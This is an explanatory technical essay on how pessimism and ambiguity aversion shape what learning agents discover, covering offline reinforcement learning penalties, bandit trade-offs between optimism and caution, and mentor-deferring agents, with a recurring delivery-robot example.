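$$V_\phi(a,w)=\phi^{-1}\Big(\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\phi\big(U(a,\nu)\big)\Big)$$

Here $U(a,\nu)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ if model $\nu$ is right. If $\phi$ is a straight line, the formula gives the ordinary average. The more $\phi$ bends downwards, the closer the result is to the lowest payoff among the models. With $\phi(U)=-e^{-\alpha U}$, $\alpha$ measures the aversion.

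The high-stakes game is least attractive to a player who believes that its strangers either all call heads or all call tails, with equal probability. The game's value under this belief is 1.80 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.68 at $\alpha = 1$. It falls below the low-stakes game's 1.5 at an $\alpha$ of about 0.26, and at higher $\alpha$ a player can get stuck on the low-stakes game. A player can get stuck on the fixed payment only when $\alpha$ is at least about 3.3.

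The general proof compares two players who have the same beliefs but differ in how averse they are to ambiguity. The less averse player has settled on action $a^*$. Both players know the expected payoff of $a^*$ from experience, so their attitudes to ambiguity don't affect its value. An untested action is worth no more to the more averse player than to the less averse one. So if the less averse player has no reason to switch from $a^*$, neither does the more averse player.

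Confidence widths have the same effect in a learning algorithm. At the junction, the rule based on them scored the ring road at 0.60 and the alley at 0.40. Suppose the robot then records 10,000 trips on the ring road, which shrinks that street's width to 0.01 and raises its score to about 0.69. The alley still scores 0.40, even if its true value is 0.90, and the wider gap between the scores makes the robot less likely to try it.

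The theorem requires players to observe their own payoffs. If they can't, even the game they play every day remains ambiguous to them. A player who assumes the worst case then always chooses the fixed payment, while a player who goes by averages never does.

If what players learn doesn't depend on their own actions, every type of player ends up with an action that is truly best against what the others do. A traffic service that reported the day's results for both roads would therefore lead the delivery robot to the better road, provided the robot's models include the true one.

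Randomising can also remove the difference. Tossing a coin to choose between heads and tails in the high-stakes game earns 2 on average, whatever the strangers do. A worst-case player that could commit to the result of the toss would always play that game. But once the coin has come up heads, the player faces a bet on heads with a worst case of 0, and would rather take the fixed payment. A program can commit to a random result more easily than a person can. Randomising doesn't help the delivery robot, because any mixture that includes the hill road has a worst case below 0.7.

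### Agents that experiment on purpose

The players above care only about the current round. A player that also cares about later rounds has a reason to try unfamiliar actions, because it can later use what it learns. In their 2019 paper, Battigalli and colleagues study such a player, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans its experiments. They prove that it still ends up in a self-confirming equilibrium with probability 1, as long as at least one of its models eventually predicts the results of its own strategy correctly. The player eventually learns all it can from the actions it keeps taking, so repeating them has no further value as an experiment.

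In one example, a third of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are yellow or green. The player bets on black or yellow each round, wins 1 if it is right, and sees only whether it won. It thinks the share of yellow balls is equally likely to be two thirds, one third or zero. A bet on black wins a third of the time in all three cases, so the player learns nothing about the share of yellow from it.

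A player that goes by averages values both bets equally for one round, so it prefers yellow if it cares at all about later rounds. A player with $\alpha = 1$ that values each round at 39% of the one before also tries yellow. Trying it once lowers the value of the first round by about 0.037, because the odds are unknown, but raises the value of later rounds by about 0.044. The player stays with yellow after a win and goes back to black after a loss. At $\alpha = 2$, the first-round reduction is about 0.071 and the later gain only 0.041, so the player bets on black forever. If two thirds of the balls are yellow, it wins half as often as it could.

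Battigalli and colleagues call it a *certainty trap* when a player keeps choosing an action with known odds and so learns nothing about the alternatives. They prove that if an ambiguity-neutral player, which goes by averages, would stop experimenting, an ambiguity-averse player with the same beliefs would stop too. If only one action has unknown odds, the averse player also stops no later than the neutral one. And whenever the averse player ends up with the best action, the neutral player does too.

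With only one ambiguous action, however, the degree of ambiguity aversion does not change the set of actions a player can settle on. If the delivery robot averaged, it would also stay in the valley with weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 instead of 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06, because the hill would then average 0.60. Some beliefs would keep either kind of robot in the valley, though more would keep the pessimist there. But in the high-stakes game, heads and tails are both untested, and a belief that makes one look bad makes the other look good, so no belief can deter a player that goes by averages from trying both.

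Ambiguity aversion can occasionally help a player learn the truth. In another example from the same paper, a player can bet aggressively, bet conservatively or not bet at all. The aggressive bet pays 9 on average in a good world and 1 in a bad one. The conservative bet pays exactly 5 in the good world and exactly 4 in the bad one, and not betting pays 4.2. Suppose the player thinks both worlds are equally likely and cares only about the current round. If it maximizes its average payoff, it bets aggressively. Even in the good world, this bet pays nothing one time in ten, and after such a loss the player stops betting and never finds out which world it is in. A moderately ambiguity-averse player bets conservatively, learns from the exact payoff that the world is good, and bets aggressively from then on. In this example the safer bet is also more informative, which Battigalli and colleagues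 think is unlikely in practice.

They also note that an ambiguity-averse player will typically pay more than others to be told which model is right. It values this information but dislikes the uncertain actions that would reveal it, which is one reason to give a pessimistic agent someone to ask.

Even patient experimenters can keep some false beliefs. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) compares two beliefs that might deter crime. If people believe that lightning strikes criminals, patient young people will commit a few crimes, learn that the belief is false, and keep committing crimes. The Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian body of law, relied on the belief that the guilty were more likely to drown. It had the accused leap into a river, and put the accuser to death if the accused survived. To learn that the guilty and the innocent are equally likely to drown, somebody would have to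 accuse an innocent person.

In the paper's model, accusers can act only after a crime. Crimes are rare, so an accuser would seldom be able to use what it learned from an experiment, and experimenting isn't worth the risk. False beliefs about situations two or more steps away from normal behaviour therefore tend to last longer than false beliefs about situations one step away. A delivery robot's belief about which turn to take beyond the hill would be one of these longer-lasting beliefs.

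### When the agent also distrusts its models

So far, the players have worried only about which of their models is right. In his 2026 thesis, Formenti also lets them worry that all their models are wrong. The set of equilibria then no longer necessarily grows as the players become more averse to uncertainty.

In a simplified version of his counterexample, a player can take a sure 0.5 or a bet that pays 1 if the opponent plays "left" and 0 otherwise. The opponent always plays left, and the player sees this every time. It still imagines that the true probability of left might be some other number $p$, but pays a cost for departing from what it has seen. It values the bet at

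$$\min_{p}\;\big[\,p + c\,(1-p)^2\,\big]$$

where a lower $c$ means more fear of a wrong model. At $c = 1$ the minimum is 0.75, so the player keeps betting. At $c = 0.4$ it is 0.4, so the player switches to the sure 0.5. More aversion has removed an equilibrium. The earlier proof relied on the tested action having a settled value, and this player distrusts even an action that it has tested thoroughly. MOPO's practical penalty can have a similar effect, because it also charges for random variation, which doesn't go away with more data.

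Formenti restores the growth result with two assumptions. Players must observe their payoffs, and they must consider only those departures from a model that would produce the same observations after the action in question. The player in the example observes its payoffs but breaks the second assumption, because it fears that the opponent often plays right, which it would have noticed. Formenti also proves, without either assumption, that more informative feedback never adds equilibria. He leaves open how such players would learn to reach an equilibrium, and suggests Giacomo Lanzani's work as one starting point.

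### Agents without pessimism get stuck too

Battigalli and colleagues' 2019 paper also describes a seller with two possible prices. At the low price, nine in ten customers buy. At the high price, either eight in ten buy or nobody does, and the seller thinks both equally likely. Suppose that eight in ten would buy at the high price, and that the profit per sale is 1 at the low price and 2.5 at the high one. The seller would then earn, on average, 0.9 per customer at the low price and 2 at the high price.

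A worst-case seller never tries the high price. A seller that goes by averages and considers only the next customer does try it, because its expected revenue is 1.0, compared with 0.9 for the low price. If the high price does work, the customer buys four times in five, which proves to the seller that it works. If the customer walks away instead, the seller's probability that the high price works falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Its expected revenue drops to 0.33, and the seller goes back to the low price for good. Pessimism therefore raises the chance of getting stuck at the low price from 20% to 100%.

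Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out exactly when this can happen to a *greedy* algorithm, which fits a reward model to its data and takes the action that the model ranks highest. They call a false model a *decoy* if its top-ranked action is not the best one but the model predicts that action's reward correctly. If the class of models contains a decoy, an algorithm that starts with one sample of each action has some chance of taking the decoy's top-ranked action forever, even though the class also contains the true model. If there is no decoy, the algorithm's total expected loss grows only logarithmically with time.

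For the delivery robot, if the hill road is clear, the traffic and weak-bridge models are both decoys. The valley has the higher value under both, and both correctly predict that value as 0.7. If the robot knew that the two roads' values add up to 1.6, there would be no decoy, since 0.7 for the valley would imply 0.9 for the hill. However, Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys are the normal case. In several standard classes of problem, including those with linear rewards, greedy algorithms can fail on almost every problem. They do better when rewards are linear and the situation varies enough between decisions to make them try different actions anyway. Even when a greedy algorithm can get stuck, the chance of it may be very small.

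*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) compares optimists and pessimists in a model where customers arrive one at a time, see all the earlier results for two products and choose one. Learning fails if all but a few customers choose the worse product. When everybody goes by the average results, the probability of failure depends on how far apart the products are. When everybody is pessimistic, to whatever degree, the paper proves a similar minimum probability of failure, though strong pessimists may fail more often. A small share of sufficiently optimistic customers greatly reduces the losses, because they keep trying the product that the others have given up on.

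### How far the economics applies to learning agents

The basic argument assumes only one agent, a fixed environment and rewards the agent can see. It therefore applies to a pessimistic agent that learns from its own actions. This agent becomes more certain about the results of the actions it already takes, while its reward estimates for all other actions stay low.

The results about other players mostly don't apply to the robot. In matching pennies, the strangers call heads half the time because their opponents could exploit any other pattern. A road doesn't respond to the robot like that. But if many robots used the same roads, their choices would change the traffic, and the results for games would become relevant again.

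Equilibrium results also identify where learning *can* stop, given some belief, but not how likely a particular agent is to stop there. Battigalli and colleagues' comparisons of how soon and how well players settle are closer to what an engineer would want to know. But most require that only one action has unknown odds, and all assume actions don't affect which situations come next, whereas a delivery robot's action decides where it will be next and could destroy the robot.

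CQL, MOPO and MOReL are further from the theory because they don't act while they learn. Their estimates can be wrong even for actions in the dataset. Evidence from the first day of deployment may contradict those estimates, but it has no effect unless somebody retrains the policy.

In a neural network, estimates for different actions share weights, so training on more valley trips can raise or lower the estimate for the hill road without any new evidence about the hill. An unobserved error in such an agent may therefore change over time, and could become large enough to affect what the agent does.

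## How much does pessimism cost, and what happens when the agent may collect data again?

Avoiding the alley can leave the robot 0.20 per trip worse off or better off by the same amount, depending on the alley's true value. Which outcome is more typical depends on the dataset, so researchers have compared pessimistic methods with non-pessimistic ones.

### Averaging over models instead of assuming the worst

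Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, replace the worst case with an average. Their agent looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim P_{\mathcal D}}\big[J(\pi,m)\big]$$

where $J(\pi,m)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in world model $m$, and $P_{\mathcal D}$ is the probability of each model given the dataset. The policy can also use its memory of what has happened so far, so the agent can try something uncertain and go back if it turns out badly.

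Their example is a slot machine with two arms and 100 pulls. The dataset covers only one arm, which pays out half the time. The models in an ensemble trained on this data disagree roughly ten times as much about the other arm as about the known one. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent pulls the known arm 100 times, whatever the other one is worth. Without the penalty, it learns in simulation to try the unknown arm for a while and then stay with the better one. Suppose the trial takes ten pulls and always identifies the better arm. Compared with always pulling the known arm, the agent then loses 2 points of reward on average if the unknown arm pays out 30% of the time, and gains 30 points if it pays out 80% of the time.

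This agent's weights are fixed during deployment, as with CQL, MOPO and MOReL, but it can use its memory to correct a false belief about the arm.

The full algorithm, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), trains 100 world models on the dataset. Each simulated run uses one of them from start to finish, so the agent can practise working out which world it is in. NEUBAY doesn't penalise uncertainty, but it ends a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. This is still somewhat cautious, but unlike MOReL, NEUBAY doesn't punish the agent for reaching that point.

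Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It set a new record on 7 of them, 3 by a statistically significant margin. On average, though, it scored below the best pessimistic model-based method in every group of tasks: 80.1 against 83.6 on D4RL's simulated robots, 64.7 against 73.3 on NeoRL (a similar collection with narrower data), 21.1 against 28.1 on object manipulation, and 28.8 against 64.9 in mazes. The older methods MOPO and CQL scored lower than NEUBAY on the D4RL robots, at 70.3 and 61.6.

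NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with fairly broad coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues suspect that its ensemble represents the plausible models poorly when the data are narrow, in which case averaging over the ensemble would help little.

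They also added a penalty to NEUBAY and left everything else unchanged. This comparison comes closest to measuring how much pessimism alone lowers scores. The table gives average scores and leaves out tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Strength of penalty | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL robots | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
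| Object manipulation | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A mild penalty barely lowers the score on the D4RL robots, while a heavy one lowers it by more than a quarter. The table probably overstates these losses somewhat, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty. They tuned them separately for each dataset by testing in the true environment, which a real user of offline learning often can't do.

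The effect of a penalty also varies widely across datasets, which the averages don't show. On one hopping-robot dataset, NEUBAY scored 54 without a penalty and 106 with a suitable one. Heavy penalties did significant harm on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets but made little difference on datasets that included expert data. This fits the slot-machine example, since an agent with expert data has little to gain from trying the unknown arm.

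On the robots, memory contributed less than the example suggests. Without it, NEUBAY's average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robots and rose slightly on NeoRL, so most of its score there doesn't come from correcting its beliefs during deployment. In the mazes, however, removing memory lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

### Uneven penalties can do more harm than large ones

Subtracting 5 from the value of every street at the junction doesn't change the robot's choice, because the ring road still has the highest value. But subtracting 0.15 from the ring road's value alone makes the robot take the main street.

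Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, make a related argument about situations an agent hasn't met. They use a simulated two-joint arm whose hand must reach the centre of a circle. During training, the shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, but in the test it can be anywhere on the circle. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements are best, so a network that learns this symmetry will cope with every position.

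The researchers trained networks to reproduce deliberately low values, only some of which respected the symmetry. The table shows the average return in new positions. The best possible return is about 1.

| Largest underestimate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric values | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric values | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Symmetric underestimates of up to 10 led to better results than asymmetric underestimates of only 0.1. Weltevrede and colleagues prove more generally that an infinitely wide network will very probably choose the best action in new positions if the pessimism is symmetric and the best action is far enough ahead of the others, no matter how large the underestimates are.

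In offline learning, penalties are small where data are plentiful and large elsewhere, so the dataset determines where the agent is pessimistic. Trained on expert data from a single shoulder position, IQL, a popular offline algorithm, scored only 0.49 in new positions. Adding rotated copies of the data raised the score to 0.94, and an extra loss that pushes the policy to give the same output for an observation and its rotated copy raised it to 0.98. With data from a poor policy, the score was 0.32 with neither change, 0.61 with rotated copies and 0.85 with the extra loss.

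The evidence comes from one simulated arm, and the developer has to know the symmetry in advance. The agent can then apply what it learned from recorded situations to unrecorded ones without new data, but its conclusions can be wrong if the symmetry isn't real. For example, a delivery robot built to treat all bridges alike would apply what it had learned on sound bridges to the weak one.

### Do penalties help because the world model is wrong?

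MOPO and similar methods simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from recorded states, so that the model's errors don't accumulate. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that these short simulations cause another problem.

Suppose the robot simulates one step from the junction, and the alley leads to a courtyard that isn't in the log. The Bellman backup sets the alley's value to the reward on the way plus the discounted value of the courtyard. But no simulation ever starts in the courtyard, so training never updates the courtyard's value. If the network initially gives the courtyard a value of 5, and the alley brings no reward, the alley gets a value of 4.95. This error is in the value function, and the world model may still be entirely right about where the alley leads.

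Sims and colleagues use the term *edge-of-reach states* for states that a simulation can reach on its last step but never earlier. The policy chooses actions with high estimated values, so it moves toward the states whose values are most overestimated. These overestimates then spread to the states that lead there.

The researchers replaced the learned model with the true simulator to test whether penalties compensate for a faulty world model. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty falls to zero. If model errors were the only problem, the agent should have done at least as well as before. The table shows average scores over nine D4RL datasets for MOBILE, a later method that, like MOPO, penalises uncertain predictions, and for the researchers' own method, RAVL.

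| Method | Learned model | True simulator |
|---|---|---|
| MOBILE | 96.7 | 38.5 |
| RAVL | 93.8 | 96.0 |

With the true simulator, MOBILE lost more than 80% of its score on five of the nine datasets, though it scored about the same as before on two running-robot datasets. RAVL trains several value functions and uses their lowest estimate, so it is still pessimistic, but about values instead of the world model's predictions.

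Two further results support this explanation. On a walking-robot dataset, an agent trained without penalties learned values that would have required rewards of around 100 million per step. The rewards in its simulations stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones, so exaggerated rewards can't have caused the high values. In a simpler task, where a point moves around a plane, correcting just the values of edge-of-reach states fixed the problem, although these were only 0.4% of the states in training.

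Penalties for uncertainty in the world model still work in practice because they deter the agent from edge-of-reach states, an effect their designers didn't intend. These states tend to lie far from the data, where uncertainty also tends to be higher.

This also explains why NEUBAY needs long simulations. The estimated value at the end of a simulation of $H$ steps is weighted by $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.007 after 500, so an error in the estimate hardly matters after a long simulation. NEUBAY often simulates 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues made it stop simulating at a lower level of disagreement, which 10% of the recorded steps exceed, its average score on the D4RL robot tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5 and its value estimates rose far above its real performance.

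Sims and colleagues point out that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks. Model errors could matter much more in a less predictable environment, and a penalty might help there for its intended reason. But a good benchmark score doesn't show that the penalty is larger where the world model is wrong.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A world model's reward predictions can also be wrong without any visible effect. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* trained five offline algorithms, including CQL and the strongly pessimistic ATAC, on a dataset whose rewards had been replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards.

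In one hopping-robot dataset, the recorded robot stayed upright for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. A robot trained with ATAC on the true rewards stayed upright for 808 steps. It stayed upright for 1,000 steps when trained on zeros and 998 when trained on reversed rewards, though neither encouraged it to stay upright.

This happens because a recorded episode ends when the robot falls, and the researchers also deleted the falls themselves from the data with wrong rewards. A falling robot therefore enters states that the data don't contain. A pessimistic agent avoids such states, and it can only do so for long by staying upright.

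The paper proves that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm comes close to solving the problem of maximising the given reward while staying within the data. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the choice of reward hardly matters. The proof also covers MOPO and MOReL, but the researchers didn't test any model-based methods.

Deleting the falls accounts for some of the effect. Trained on data from random actions with the true rewards, ATAC stayed upright for 79 steps. With the falls deleted from that data, it stayed upright for 567 steps with the true rewards and 959 with the reversed ones.

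The effect also depends on the data and the algorithm. Episodes with the simulated running robot never end early and always last 1,000 steps. Agents trained on wrong rewards for this robot mostly did no better than plain imitation. On a medium-quality dataset for it, CQL scored 57 with the true rewards and about 43 with any of the wrong ones. On similar data for a walking robot, CQL scored 81 with the true rewards and between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones. But CQL scored only 2 with the *true* rewards once the falls were deleted from the walking data, so the wrong rewards may not have caused the low scores.

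The researchers also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and type of reward, using the true score. A developer who had only the wrong rewards couldn't have done this.

Good behaviour can therefore hide an error in the reward model. Suppose the delivery robot's log comes from careful drivers who were almost never late, and a sign error makes the reward model favour late parcels. A strongly pessimistic robot still delivers on time, because the log contains hardly any late deliveries. A test on the same roads would give good results, so the developers would have no reason to check the reward model.

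Later they might add data from careless drivers or reduce the penalty. The robot could then choose to be late, and the faulty reward model would begin to steer it towards lateness. Something similar happened on a running-robot dataset that gives the agent more choice because it mixes expert and medium-quality behaviour. CQL scored 75 on it with the true rewards and 42 with reversed ones.

As a simple check, the paper suggests training the agent again on deliberately wrong rewards. If its score barely changes, the original score is weak evidence that the reward model was right.

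### What can go wrong when a cautious agent goes online

In *offline-to-online learning*, an agent first trains on recorded data and then keeps learning from its own actions. The robot could now drive down the alley and correct its estimate, but its earlier training may make it avoid the alley.

Performance can also drop soon after the agent goes online. Suppose pessimistic training has given the ring road a value of −2 and the alley a value of −5, when their true values are 0.70 and 0.50. The order is right, so the robot drives well. Then it tries the alley, earns 0.50 and raises its estimate for the alley far above −2. The alley now looks better than the ring road, so the robot switches to the worse street until further training corrects the ring road's value too.

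Cal-QL (calibrated Q-learning), which Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes CQL to prevent this. It stops lowering a value once that value falls below the estimated return of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the log. At the junction, that return is 0.64, the average reward over the 300 recorded trips. The ring road's value of 0.70 is higher, and the penalty can't push it far below 0.64, so a trip down the alley that earns 0.50 no longer looks like an improvement.

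This puts the values on a realistic scale, but it doesn't give the robot a particular reason to try the alley. How much an agent should explore depends partly on how long it will be in use.

### When to be pessimistic and when to be optimistic

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies this question for slot machines. The agent starts with some recorded pulls of each arm, then makes $T$ pulls of its own. As before, the pessimist judges each arm by the lower end of its confidence interval, and the optimist by the upper end.

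With the confidence widths used earlier, the upper ends at the junction are 0.67 for the main street, 0.80 for the ring road and 1.40 for the alley, so the optimist takes the alley. If the alley is worth 0.50, each trip yields 0.20 less than a trip on the ring road, but also narrows the alley's interval. If the new trips average 0.50 and the widths stay at $1/\sqrt{n}$, the optimist makes at most 36 trips down the alley, however long it operates, and loses about 7 in total.

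If the alley is worth 0.90, the pessimist instead loses 0.20 per trip. Its loss reaches 7 after about 36 trips and keeps growing. A robot that will make only five more trips loses at most 1 by being cautious, but one that will make thousands could lose hundreds.

Sentenac and colleagues prove general bounds of this kind. They compare each rule with the best arm and with the *logging policy*, which picks arms in the same proportions as the log. The second comparison matters to a company that doesn't want its new system to do worse than the old one. The table applies the paper's formulas to the junction's log of 196, 100 and 4 trips to show the scale of the worst-case total loss, ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

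| New trips | Optimist, against best street | Pessimist, against best street | Optimist, against logging policy | Pessimist, against logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 30 | 150 | 30 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 173 | 5,000 | 173 | 867 |

On a single trip, the pessimist has a much better guarantee relative to the logging policy, because an optimist may pick a street just because the log has little data on it. Over 10,000 trips, the optimist has the better guarantee on both measures. If the log had contained 100 trips on each street, optimism would have been at least as good for any number of trips, up to the factors that the table ignores.

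The pessimist can perform poorly in the long run, so its poor long-run guarantee isn't just a weakness of the proof. Sentenac and colleagues construct a case in which the best arm has the fewest recorded pulls and the other arms give a fixed reward. If the best arm looks too uncertain on the first round, the pessimist never picks it. With four recorded pulls of that arm, the expected loss is at least 0.07 per round, no matter how many rounds follow.

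Their algorithm, OTO (for "offline-to-online"), switches between the pessimistic and optimistic rules using an exploration budget. It sets a benchmark slightly below the reward that the pessimistic choice almost certainly provides, so each pessimistic choice adds a little to the budget. OTO makes the optimistic choice only if the budget would stay positive even with that arm's reward at the lower end of its interval. If OTO knows how many rounds remain, it also counts what pessimistic choices in those rounds could add to the budget, so it can explore earlier in a long deployment.

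A parameter $\alpha$ sets how much exploration each pessimistic choice allows later. At $\alpha = 0$, OTO always follows the pessimist, and at high values it behaves more like the optimist. If the number of rounds is known, its loss against the logging policy is at most $(1+\alpha)\beta$ per round with high probability, where $\beta$ is the uncertainty about the logging policy's own reward. At the junction, $\beta$ is roughly 0.09 before a logarithmic factor. OTO's loss against the best arm is at most about the optimist's bound plus a term proportional to $1/(\alpha\beta)$. Exploring less therefore protects the agent in the short run but makes it slower to find the best arm.

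These results are for slot machines, where a bad pull loses only one round's reward. An exploration budget based on average rewards wouldn't be enough to protect a robot from the weak bridge.

### The same trade-off with a learned world model

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines agents that train inside a world model before they go online. The researchers trained a range of policies on the same data, from the one with the highest return predicted by the model to the one that stayed where the model was most certain.

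The most cautious policy did best when the online task was the same as the recorded one, but the policy with the highest predicted return did best when the researchers changed the gravity, friction, noise and rewards. The paper reports the same reversal in four other settings.

It calls the policy with the highest predicted return "optimistic". This policy gives little weight to uncertainty but, unlike the optimist at the junction, gets no bonus for trying uncertain actions. The comparison therefore suggests that caution learned offline can hinder adaptation to a changed task, but it doesn't test whether deliberately seeking uncertainty would help.

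The paper's method, HiP3, keeps several of these policies. At each online step, a bandit algorithm chooses one of them based on the current state, and HiP3 then trains the chosen policy further. The table shows average scores over 12 D4RL datasets after 100,000 online steps. MBPO, the third method, is an ordinary model-based algorithm that starts without any recorded data.

| Method | Same task | Changed task |
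|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| MBPO | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |

Cal-QL's average on the same task combines scores of about 10 on the three datasets of random actions and 84 on the other nine, which had better data. MBPO, which started with no recorded data, scored 72. Pessimism may not be why Cal-QL did so much worse than MBPO with random data, because MBPO learns a world model and Cal-QL doesn't.

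On a walking-robot dataset with expert data, HiP3 scored 79 when the task stayed the same, while Cal-QL scored 110. HiP3 also still loses performance at the start of online training. Before then, it tries out its policies on the new task to make a shortlist, which gives it some extra information. Making the shortlist from recorded data instead lowered its average on four of the changed tasks from 82 to 78, still far above Cal-QL's 30.

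HiP3 retrains its world model on what it observes online, so it could correct some of the model's errors. But its scores, like the other benchmark scores in this section, measure only return, not whether the world model became more accurate off-distribution. In a simulator, researchers could check this by taking the actions that the trained policy avoids and comparing the results with the model's predictions.

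## How do mentor-deferring agents work, and what do their guarantees promise?

A pessimistic robot may never test the hill road by itself, but it can learn from a mentor who does. Cohen and Hutter added a mentor to the worst-case rule from the first section and proved three results about the combination. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler agent whose caution comes from its reward scale. No computer could run either agent at full scale, but the proofs cover a very wide range of environments, including ones where a single action can do permanent harm.

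### When Cohen and Hutter's agent asks for help

At every step, the agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value, $Y$, across its most probable world models, which together have more than a share $\beta$ of the weight. For the delivery robot with $\beta = 0.9$, this policy is to take the valley road, and $Y$ is 0.7.

The agent then decides whether to follow this policy or let the mentor choose. For this it also keeps *mentor models*, which are policies that the mentor might be following, and updates their weights only when the mentor acts. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value $X$ that this mentor would achieve in this world. Finally, it draws a random positive number $Z$, for example between 0 and 2, and defers if

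$$X > Y + Z \quad\text{or}\quad Y = 0$$

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that its mentor always takes the hill road or always takes the valley road. It draws both the hill mentor and the clear-road model with probability 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. $X$ is then 0.9, which is 0.2 more than $Y$, so the robot defers if $Z$ is below 0.2, which happens one time in ten. No other draw gives an $X$ above 0.7, so the robot defers on 0.40 × 0.10 = 4% of mornings, or about once in 25 days.

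If the mentor then takes the hill road with a full load and arrives safely, the trip refutes the weak-bridge model. If the trip's result was also twice as probable under the clear-road model as under the traffic model, the clear-road model's weight rises to 0.92. That is more than $\beta$, so the robot considers only this model and starts taking the hill road itself. The mentor needs to know in advance that the bridge is sound, because the robot crosses it.

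If the mentor takes the valley road instead, the robot concludes that the mentor always will. $X$ can then never exceed 0.7, so the robot never asks again and learns nothing more about the hill.

The condition $Y = 0$, which Cohen and Hutter call the *zero condition*, covers situations in which every plan might lead to disaster. It doesn't make the robot with $\beta = 0.9$ hand over to the mentor when the landslide closes the valley road, because the hill's worst case is still above 0. At $\beta = 0.95$ the hill's worst case is 0, and if staying at the depot might also earn nothing, the robot is certain to hand over.

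Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. This ensures that the zero condition applies only a finite number of times.

### At least as good as the mentor, eventually

The performance result says that, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^{\pi^\beta}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^m}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big]\ge 0$$

where $\mu$ is the true environment and $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy. In the long run, a mentor that took over for good could do no more than negligibly better than the agent. The comparison starts from the history $h_{<t}$ that the agent has actually reached. A robot that badly damaged itself in its second week could therefore still satisfy the inequality, if the mentor couldn't do any better with a damaged robot.

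The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy stayed better by some fixed margin at infinitely many steps. The true world model and the true mentor model both keep some weight, so the agent would keep sampling the two together and would keep deferring. Each time, it would learn more about what happens when the mentor acts, until all the models in its set predicted the next step correctly, then the next two, and eventually the next hundred. If the mentor's advantage came within those steps, the agent's worst-case rule would already favour doing what the mentor does. So the advantage would have to lie further and further in the future. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, everything more than 50 steps away is worth at most about 0.005, and this bound shrinks with distance until it falls below the margin.

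The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, "heads" gives a reward of 1, "tails" gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however close $\beta$ is to 1, so raising $\beta$ doesn't turn it into a copy of its mentor. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that an agent with $\beta = 0.99$ should act on any pattern it is more than 99% sure of, and that people often overlook such patterns.

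The second result is that the probability of deferring goes to 0, again with probability 1. The agent may still keep deferring forever. For example, an agent that defers with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ would defer about 7 times in its first thousand steps, 14 times in its first million, and infinitely often in an endless life.

Neither result bounds how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter would have liked finite bounds, but they note that nobody can bound an agent's total loss in general if some actions are irreversible.

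### Leaving first times to the mentor

The third result concerns safety. An *event* here is any property of the history, up to and including the latest action, that a program could check. "The robot has just driven onto the hill bridge" is an example. For an event $E$ that has never happened, the probability that the agent never causes it before the mentor does is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

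where $w(\mu)$ is the weight that the agent gives to the true environment at the start.

The proof uses a twin of the true environment, a model that makes the same predictions until somebody drives onto the bridge and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until somebody does, the observations can't favour either model, so the twin's weight stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent's set of models includes the twin, and any plan that starts by driving onto the bridge has a worst case of 0. The agent then picks a plan whose worst case is above 0. If there isn't one, the zero condition applies and the mentor decides.

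If the bridge is sound, the twin is false, and the guarantee relies on an error that the robot never observes. The robot stays off the bridge because of the twin, and only a crossing could refute the twin. The mentor is the only one likely to cross first.

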